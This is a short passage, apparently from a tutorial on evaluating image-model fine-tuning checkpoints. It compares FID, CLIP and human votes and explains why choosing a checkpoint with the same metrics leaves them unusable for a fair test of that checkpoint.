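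These results justify keeping the checkpoint at 600 updates, but the improvement is smaller than the 18% drop in FID suggests, since the CLIP ratio fell by only 5%. If the votes had split evenly, the developer would have had no evidence that people could see a benefit, and the base model would have been the safer choice. If the developer tried the checkpoint at 300 updates next, they would be using CLIP and the votes to choose between checkpoints, so a fair test of that checkpoint would need a new reserved extractor and new votes.
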